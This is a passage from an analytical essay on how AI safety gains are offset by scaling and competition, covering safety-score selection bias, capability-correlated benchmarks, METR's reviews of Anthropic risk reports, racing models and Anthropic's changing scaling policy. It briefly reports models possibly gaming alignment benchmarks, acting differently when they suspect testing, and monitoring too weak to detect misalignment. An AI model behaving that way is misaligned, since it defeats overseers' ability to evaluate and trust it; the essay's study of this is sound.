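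The overrating grows with the number of developers. With three, the top-rated developer would typically have a rating about 2.3 times the average but be only about 1.5 times as safe as average. With ten, those figures would be about 4.5 and 2.1. Something similar can happen inside one company. If its staff test ten versions of a safeguard and keep the one with the best score, that score probably overstates how well it works.

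A regulator could correct for this if it knew r, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in safety. A developer's likely safety is its rating raised to the power r, so a rating of 4 becomes 4^0.5 = 2 when r is 0.5. To estimate r, the regulator could have separate teams rate the same developers and see how well they agree. But if an expert has already allowed for how safe AI companies usually are, the rating includes this correction, and applying it again would make the regulator too strict.

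### Scores that rise with capability

A stronger model may get a better safety score just because it is stronger. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happened. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They used the first principal component as each model's capability score. This is the weighted combination of test scores that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

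Ren and colleagues found that two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. Each test correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was about as good a test of capability as they were.

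These figures are dated, since the models included Llama 3 and Mixtral. Both tests also measure how much people like a model's answers, which is a poor guide to whether it could cause a catastrophe. But the paper found high correlations with general capability for many other safety tests, and it was hard to predict which ones. A low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than general capability, not that the test is good.

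If a regulator bases permission on a score like this, a developer can raise its score by scaling and so gain permission to scale further. Suppose the score equals actual safety times the square root of capability, and the regulator permits any capability up to the score. A developer at capability 1 doubles its safety to 2, which raises its score to 2, so it scales to capability 2. The stronger model scores 2.83, so the developer scales to capability 2.83, where the score is 3.36. The process ends at capability 4, where the score is also 4. The hazard is then 4/2, or 2%, and the offset is 3, although the regulator believes it is enforcing a 1% ceiling. If the score rose in full proportion to capability, the developer would never reach a limit.

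Some of the rise in scores may be genuine. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if someone misuses them. Scores on a test that covers only accidents would then improve while the danger from misuse grew. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A regulator could go further and compare each model only with others of similar capability, so that a developer couldn't improve its score just by building a bigger model.

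Another problem with alignment benchmarks, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game them. If it has, adjusting for capability won't help, because the score can rise without any change in capability or safety.

### Developers that misjudge their own safety

A developer may believe its own inflated safety score. Trammell considers two such errors in a model where the developer weighs capability against survival. In one, the developer always thinks it has twice as much safety as it does. In the other, it overrates each further gain, so when safety doubles, it believes safety has quadrupled.

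With the constant error, the developer chooses capability 2S − k instead of S − k, where k is the value it puts on life without AI. If it overrates each gain by treating safety as S², it chooses S² − k. It could also underrate each gain and treat safety as √S. For k = 1 and no limit on useful capability, the actual chances of survival are:

| Safety S | Correct belief | Always believes safety is twice as high | Overrates each gain | Underrates each gain |
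|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 22% | 22% | 81% |
| 4 | 47% | 17% | 2% | 78% |
| 16 | 39% | 14% | almost 0 | 83% |

The constant error greatly reduces survival, but it doesn't change whether safety work raises or lowers it. Survival falls as S rises, as it does for a developer with correct beliefs, and in both cases it would rise if k were negative. Overrating each gain makes the compensation much stronger, while underrating each gain weakens it enough that survival rises between S = 4 and S = 16.

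So whether a developer is generally overconfident matters less than whether its overconfidence grows as its safeguards improve. The score that rose with the square root of capability is an example. Once the developer has scaled as far as it is allowed to, an actual safety of 2 looks like 4, and an actual safety of 4 looks like 16.

### Low risk because the models are limited

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far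 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A regulator could easily misread an agreement like this. Suppose two developers each cause a hazard of 0.25% a month, well under a 1% ceiling. One has capability 1 and safety 4, and the other has capability 0.25 and safety 1. If both get permission to build a model with capability 4, the first will cause a hazard of 1% and the second a hazard of 4%. Evidence that a model is too weak to do much harm is a good reason to keep using it, but it is little help in judging whether the developer is ready for a stronger one.

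Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of this difficulty. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A low-risk finding for the current model could therefore stop being valid after the next training run.

METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have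 disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key domains.

In November, METR looked at the same kind of risk from newer models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a conditional scaling commitment, this sort of disagreement could matter more than the agreement about risk, because crossing a threshold triggers the requirement for stronger safeguards.

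In its reports, Anthropic at least tries to estimate danger. Outside groups' ratings of companies' safety frameworks are further removed from the hazard. A rater can check whether a framework sets thresholds, lists safeguards and specifies who decides, but a company can improve all of these by rewriting a document. A high rating may be a good sign that a company takes safety seriously, but it would be a poor basis for allowing the company more risk, because the rating could double while the models and safeguards stayed the same.

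### Companies that shape their own tests

A developer usually knows more about its models than anyone else, and it often decides which tests to run, what counts as passing and which results to publish. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes the company's updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a threshold stricter, looser or clearer.

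Like the German banks with their default estimates, an AI company could get a better safety result without falsifying anything. It could look hardest for reassuring evidence, or stop testing once a model passed.

Outside assessors can also come under pressure. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review and redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR adjusted some wording and methodology in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions. Still, an assessor that wants access next time has a reason to be agreeable, and a company can choose which assessors to invite.

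Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. METR (2026) gave this as its main reason for doubting how much Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 could detect.

### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to permit less capability than the evidence seems to justify. If it halves the permitted capability, the developer rated 4 gets capability 2, and its likely hazard returns to 1%.

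A constant margin corrects a constant error, but the selection error grows with the rating. A developer rated 16 is likely to have a safety of 4. With a margin of 2, it could scale to capability 8 and cause a hazard of 2%, so it needs a margin of 4. An average developer needs no margin, and dividing its capability by 2 would leave its likely hazard at 0.5%. The margin therefore has to rise with the rating to keep every developer near the ceiling.

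Even then the developer has about an even chance of exceeding the ceiling, because the correction is based only on its likely safety. In the selection example, a regulator that wanted to be 95% sure that the developer rated 4 stayed under 1% could permit a capability of only 0.89. A developer with an average rating would be permitted 0.45, less than half of what it has now. Companies would fight this requirement very hard, but it would also give them a strong reason to help produce better evidence, since the regulator could permit them more capability if the error were smaller.

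All of this assumes the regulator knows how large the errors are. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become much more capable. A margin chosen under these conditions is a guess, though probably better than none.

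### Independent assessors

A second assessor helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two assessors rate every developer, and their errors are equal in size but unrelated. When the regulator averages their ratings, the share of the variation that reflects real differences in safety rises from a half to two-thirds. A developer with an average rating of 4 is then likely to be 2.5 times as safe as the average developer, and under the 1% ceiling it causes a hazard of about 1.6% instead of 2%. With four assessors, the hazard is about 1.3%.

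Assessors who all read the same company report are likely to share its mistakes, so adding more assessors helps little. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR still found weaknesses in the argument, and an outsider also caught the miscounted survey answer in the earlier report. But a reviewer who relies on the company's report can't easily discover something the company has overlooked.

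It is also easier to tell a safe developer from one that took an easier test when the same assessor examines several companies using common methods. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk from misaligned AI agents that these companies used internally, and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) later argued that, for misalignment risk, assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing a single model at release. Periodic assessments would also help with risk compensation because they would cover capability that a company adds between releases.

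Cotra warns against moving too quickly to verification because she thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or disprove. She thinks producing evidence is more urgent, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of it as they can so that other scientists can judge for themselves. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Using independent evaluators can reduce bias, but they are still limited to the measurement methods that exist.

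### Evaluators inside the company

An assessor with better access depends less on what the company chooses to write down. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it might help malicious people or competitors, and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess.

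EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, office space, and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. The company compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

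Under this arrangement, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing such information could itself add to the risk. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

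Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. The essay also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

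The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR's reviews have been quite critical, which is some evidence that friendships haven't silenced it, and more money could pay for more staff. But METR lacks the government backing that a bank examiner has. Embedded evaluators can narrow the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know, but if they find that a company has scaled too far, someone else has to make it stop. Anthropic set itself a target of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

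### Taking permission back

A regulator could also accept that it will sometimes be wrong and withdraw permission when it finds out. Repeating the assessment would catch many selection mistakes. If new testers use new questions to rate the developer that scored 4, their rating will average about 2, because the luck in the first rating doesn't carry over. The regulator can then reduce the permitted capability to match.

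If the developer runs at a 2% monthly hazard for six months before anyone notices, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 11.4%, compared with 5.9% at the 1% ceiling. The regulator also needs some warning before a catastrophe, and the warning signs for an AI developer are less clear than loan defaults are for a bank. By the time the regulator acts, many customers may depend on the model.

The threat of withdrawing permission may do more good than withdrawing it. A developer that expects to lose its permission if a later test goes badly has less reason to inflate the results of the first one, and may leave some margin below the limit. This only works if the developer believes the threat and later testers can find what the first ones missed. Withdrawing permission can't undo a training run that has already gone wrong, or recover model weights that a thief has copied.

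## How competition changes what a safety gain buys

Each AI developer decides how far to scale partly by watching its competitors. A developer that gets ahead wins more customers and investment, while the added danger falls on everyone, including its rivals. So when safeguards improve, a developer may use them to scale faster even if it would prefer that nobody did. But competition can also push developers to scale as fast as they can, and then a safety gain can't speed them up any further.

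### A race for a fixed prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of fixed value, such as leadership of the market, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. As in Trammell's model of a single developer, survival is exp(−C/S), but C is now the two capabilities added together. A developer with capability C₁ and a rival at C₂ wants the highest value of

exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S) × C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

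When both developers do this, each chooses a capability of S/2, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If safety doubles, both double their capability, so the offset is 1. The extra capability cancels the whole safety gain, and each developer still has an even chance of winning. A developer without a rival would already have the prize, so it would have no reason to scale.

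With three developers, each chooses 2S/3, and survival is 14%. Now suppose that money, chips and talent limit each developer to a capability of 1.

| Safety S | Capability of each, two developers | Survival | Capability of each, three developers | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 37% | 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 1 | 22% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 47% |

As S goes from 1.5 to 2, two developers take enough extra risk to cancel the entire safety gain. Three developers keep all of it because they are already at their risk limit. Adding a third developer therefore lowers the offset from 1 to 0, yet survival is lower with three developers than with two in every row. A low offset may just mean that developers are already taking all the risk they can.

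Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive model of AI competition and describes both effects. Modeling Cooperation thinks a breakthrough is very unlikely to increase total risk, because that result requires restrictive assumptions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that safety improvements can increase overall risk in a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad for a state as a disaster. If the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the states can both hold back from using it. Once safety work cuts that chance below about 17%, both use it whether they are ahead, behind or level, and the overall risk jumps. Further improvements then reduce the risk. Safety work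 starts to help sooner when the states are more hostile, because hostile states will use the powerful version even when it is quite unsafe.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the prize example, each developer chooses its capability once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm faces any risk while both are at or below the threshold. When either exceeds it, both face a hazard that depends on how far above it the leader is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

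The firms might race, always going at full speed, or pace, rising to the threshold together and then following it at speed g. Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Whether this holds depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

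| Effective hazard | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The factor 1 − g is the difference in speed between racing and pacing. If both firms race rather than pace, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), since the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. When the hazard is lower than that, both firms are better off if they both race. But if a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down doesn't reduce the rival's progress, so it lowers the firm's own profit growth by (1 − g)α. When the hazard is between these two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. The rival never slows,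 and the first firm ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is 0.3 anywhere above the threshold. At g = 0.5 the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At g = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, and either pattern is possible. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is possible. Faster safety progress encourages racing by making it less dangerous, but it also lets pacing firms go almost as fast as racing ones. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong.

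But even very fast safety progress may not rule out racing. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, a racing firm faces little risk for a long time, because it pulls away from a fast-rising threshold only slowly. With the same α and β, and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, provided the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance. So a research breakthrough could make pacing attractive to both firms and still leave them racing, because each expects the other to race.

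In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. If they have little trust that it would, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if competitors paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

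Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can race and build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside AI companies, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, could shorten the rival's delay in responding and make pacing easier to maintain.

While the firms pace, they use every safety gain to raise capability by the same amount. This adds no danger in the model, where the risk at the threshold is zero, and the offset formula would give zero divided by zero. In practice, the safety of this form of pacing depends on the actual risk at the threshold. If that risk were 0.1% a month, pacing would work like a fixed risk ceiling, and the chance of a disaster over ten years would be about 11%.

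### Audits that leave speed free

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. Gan models three companies crossing the same range of capability as in the ceiling model. Each keeps the usual 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how much to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

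If one of the three companies slows down alone, each month of delay lowers its expected payoff by about 2.75%, with 0.25% from getting the payoff later and 2.5% from giving its rivals a better chance of winning. Slowing down alone also removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing down together. A company therefore slows down alone only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0825, which is three times 2.75%. Under a common rule for all three, delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, so a cut of 0.0025 is enough.

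Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing matches the full-speed case from the ceiling model, in which development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies jointly, development takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. The 69-month figure depends on the model leaving out everyone outside the companies, who might want the benefits of AI sooner. If the rule could delay development by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

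Gan then requires every company to do more safety research:

| Share of computing power for safety | Share for capability research when racing | Risk if that share had stayed at 50% | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | about 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | about 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The two approximate figures are estimates from Gan's formulas and results. By these estimates, the companies lose about a quarter of the safety gain by racing faster, which is close to the offset for NASCAR drivers. Gan finds that if safety research becomes more productive instead, the faster race offsets 26% to 34% of the gain. The offset might be higher if the companies could speed up more. They use 25% of their computing power for safety research and 75% for capability research, which leaves none for customers and none to move.

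Most of the safety gain therefore survives competition in this model, yet the risk is still 13 times as high as under a common rule with the same safety research. The larger problem is the speed the companies had already chosen. Gan applies this to the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which includes audits but doesn't limit speed. Whether voluntary or compulsory, the audits could lower risk by increasing or improving safety work, but every company would still have as much to gain from hurrying.

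This conclusion doesn't extend to an auditor who can stop a training run, because stopping a run limits speed. Gan also doesn't model how well audits catch dangerous systems. The gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a difference of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The companies in the model choose one research share for the whole period, so, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't reward a rival for slowing down.

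In Gan's model, the race would also stop if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would raise a hazard they all share, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### People in a simulated race

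These models assume that developers weigh risks and rewards correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed how people behaved. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

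The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it. But anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

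Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Cutting the maximum from 90% to 60% is a safety gain, and since players didn't respond by taking more risk, the offset was about zero. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, but that difference wasn't statistically significant from the second round on.

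The rival's behaviour mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, although this result was statistically weaker and depended on what both players had just done. The researchers attribute this difference to fear of falling behind.

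The game's rules suggest a simpler explanation. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone far behind could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment with hardly any risk. A real catastrophe would also harm the company in second place. The players also risked only their own earnings, while a reckless AI company endangers other people, and risking a small online payment is a poor model of risking a company's future.

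If AI companies responded more to rivals than to risk, safeguards would be less likely to lead them to scale further, and society would keep more of each safety gain. But fines and liability might also deter companies less than intended, because companies would respond weakly to those costs too. And a rule that restrained one company but not its rival could make the restrained company more reckless wherever the rule didn't apply.

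### When only cautious developers follow the rules

A conditional scaling commitment may bind only the developers that take it seriously. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay, argues that safety research can backfire for this reason. When researchers show that more safeguards are necessary, only cautious companies adopt them without regulation. The safeguards slow those companies down, and reckless ones pull ahead. Their better models attract more investment and help build their successors, so the lead grows and the least careful developers end up with the most powerful AI.

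Suppose a cautious developer has safety 4, a reckless one has safety 1, and both have capability 1. The earlier formula, capability divided by safety, gives them monthly hazards of 0.25% and 1% respectively. If the cautious developer gives up half its capability, its hazard falls by 0.125 percentage points. The reckless developer cancels that reduction if it picks up some of the lost customers and adds 0.125 of capability, a quarter of what the cautious developer gave up.

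The same arithmetic supports letting the cautious developer scale. If the cautious developer adds one unit of capability, total hazard falls as long as this takes more than a quarter of a unit away from the reckless developer. This is probably the best argument for rewarding safety with permission to scale, but it assumes that the reckless developer shrinks when it loses customers, and it might race harder instead.

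The essay describes the link between caution and slowness as the weakest part of its argument. Customers may prefer a supplier less likely to leak their data, and a careless company may lose time recovering from its own failures. The essay also acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities though they differ on safety, so caution doesn't seem to have held developers back much so far. It still predicts that caution will hold them back more later, and expresses doubt that investors care much about safety.

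Gan finds that restraint by one company reduces risk, but much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all of them, the others cut their own from 50% of computing power to 35%. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. But the companies in Gan's model are equally safe, so it can't be used to estimate the harm of letting a more dangerous company take the lead.

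An earlier paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), shows how rewarding the safer developer can go wrong. It models developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance while competing for a prize, and examines what happens if one developer gets cheaper computing power. This is similar to an earned allowance, since both make it easier for the favoured developer to compete.

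Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. The rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the subsidised developer's own safety spending may not make up for it. Subsidising the less careful developer can be safer, because that developer feels less pressure to hurry and the careful one gives up less safety to keep up. A very large subsidy to one developer does reduce the risk, because its rivals can barely compete and it can concentrate on safety.

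Jensen and colleagues tested these results by computer at selected parameter values, so the results are tendencies of the model and have not been proven to hold in general. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the prize having a fixed value. A developer that wants more capability for its own sake could use its advantage to scale further, as the developer in Trammell's model does.

On a more hopeful view, rewards for safety lead other developers to match it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), another model of an AI race, finds that rewarding safe developers and punishing unsafe ones can both improve safety, but punishment can hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. The experiment gives this view some support, because players were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it.

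Permission to scale is a reward only for a developer that needs permission. A reckless developer that isn't bound by the permission rule can already scale as far as it likes, so it gains nothing by matching its rival's safety. When the rule applies to every developer, one that wants to scale has to become safer first, so it has a much stronger reason to match its rival's safety.

The scaling rule still determines whether total risk falls when the reckless developer matches its rival's safety. Suppose the reckless developer improves its safety from 1 to 4, the same as its rival's, and both scale as far as the rule permits. Under the gain-splitting rule, their combined hazard falls from 1.5% a month to 1%. Under separate risk ceilings of 1% each, it stays at 2%. Under an earned allowance that permits a hazard of 1% at safety 1 and 2% at safety 4, it rises from 3% to 4%.

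## What AI companies did as their safeguards improved or fell short

Economists and safety researchers have mostly studied permission rules that nobody has adopted. AI companies have written their own rules, and in 2026 these, along with decisions that went beyond them, delayed some models and allowed others to proceed.

### How a company policy works

A conditional scaling commitment needs a capability level that triggers it and a set of safeguards for that level. Someone has to decide whether the company has met the requirement, and something has to happen if it hasn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, covers all of this in detail. It has four thresholds:

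| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, including filters on dangerous requests | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more kinds of request, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires much better security |
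| Having enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, try ambitious security research, test alignment systematically | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

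Anthropic commits only to the middle column. It expects to meet the industry recommendations for the first and third thresholds, but doesn't guarantee it.

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. The extra check is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

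Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model past the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then wait until its own safeguards match theirs.

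That leaves out the case in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to. The policy therefore resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back only while it expects its rival to do the same.

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. An internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework,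 Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a critical capability level, and goes ahead once it judges the risk acceptable. Each of the three companies decides for itself whether a model it wants to release is safe enough.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risk below acceptable levels. However, the 2023 pledge to pause followed only "implicitly" from the system of safety levels, in the wording PC Gamer quotes.

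Anthropic revised the capability thresholds and the required safeguards several times before it dropped this promise. In October 2024 it decided that its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own should trigger further testing rather than stricter safeguards. It also moved from testing at least every three months to at least every six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

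On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level (ASL-3) so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models the same month. The timing looks bad because narrowing a standard makes it easier to meet. But Anthropic reasonably explained that the danger at this level came from many people getting answers about weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its restrictions) than through an employee stealing the model.

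The 2025 upgrade is the clearest example of a policy working as intended. To meet the standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic credits the policy with prompting this work. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Under the policy, it could release them only with the classifiers in place.

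The classifiers, however, dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons. The models they allowed Anthropic to release were also better at programming and at working without supervision, and the classifiers did little to reduce the risks from those abilities. So Anthropic may have kept most of the safety gain for biological weapons while adding to the risk of other harms. An estimate limited to biological risk would leave out that increase, and nobody has published an estimate of the total.

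On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold and dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests couldn't show definitively whether a model had crossed a threshold. A long laboratory trial of biological risk had produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of model security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough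 to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Dropping a promise openly is better than weakening the test to keep it in name. But without a binding limit, how much of a safety gain the developer gives up for more capability depends on its own caution, as in Trammell's model. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

### A threshold that didn't stop anything

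In an amended share prospectus filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its most important threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, it had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

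A company meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of this doubling, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold.

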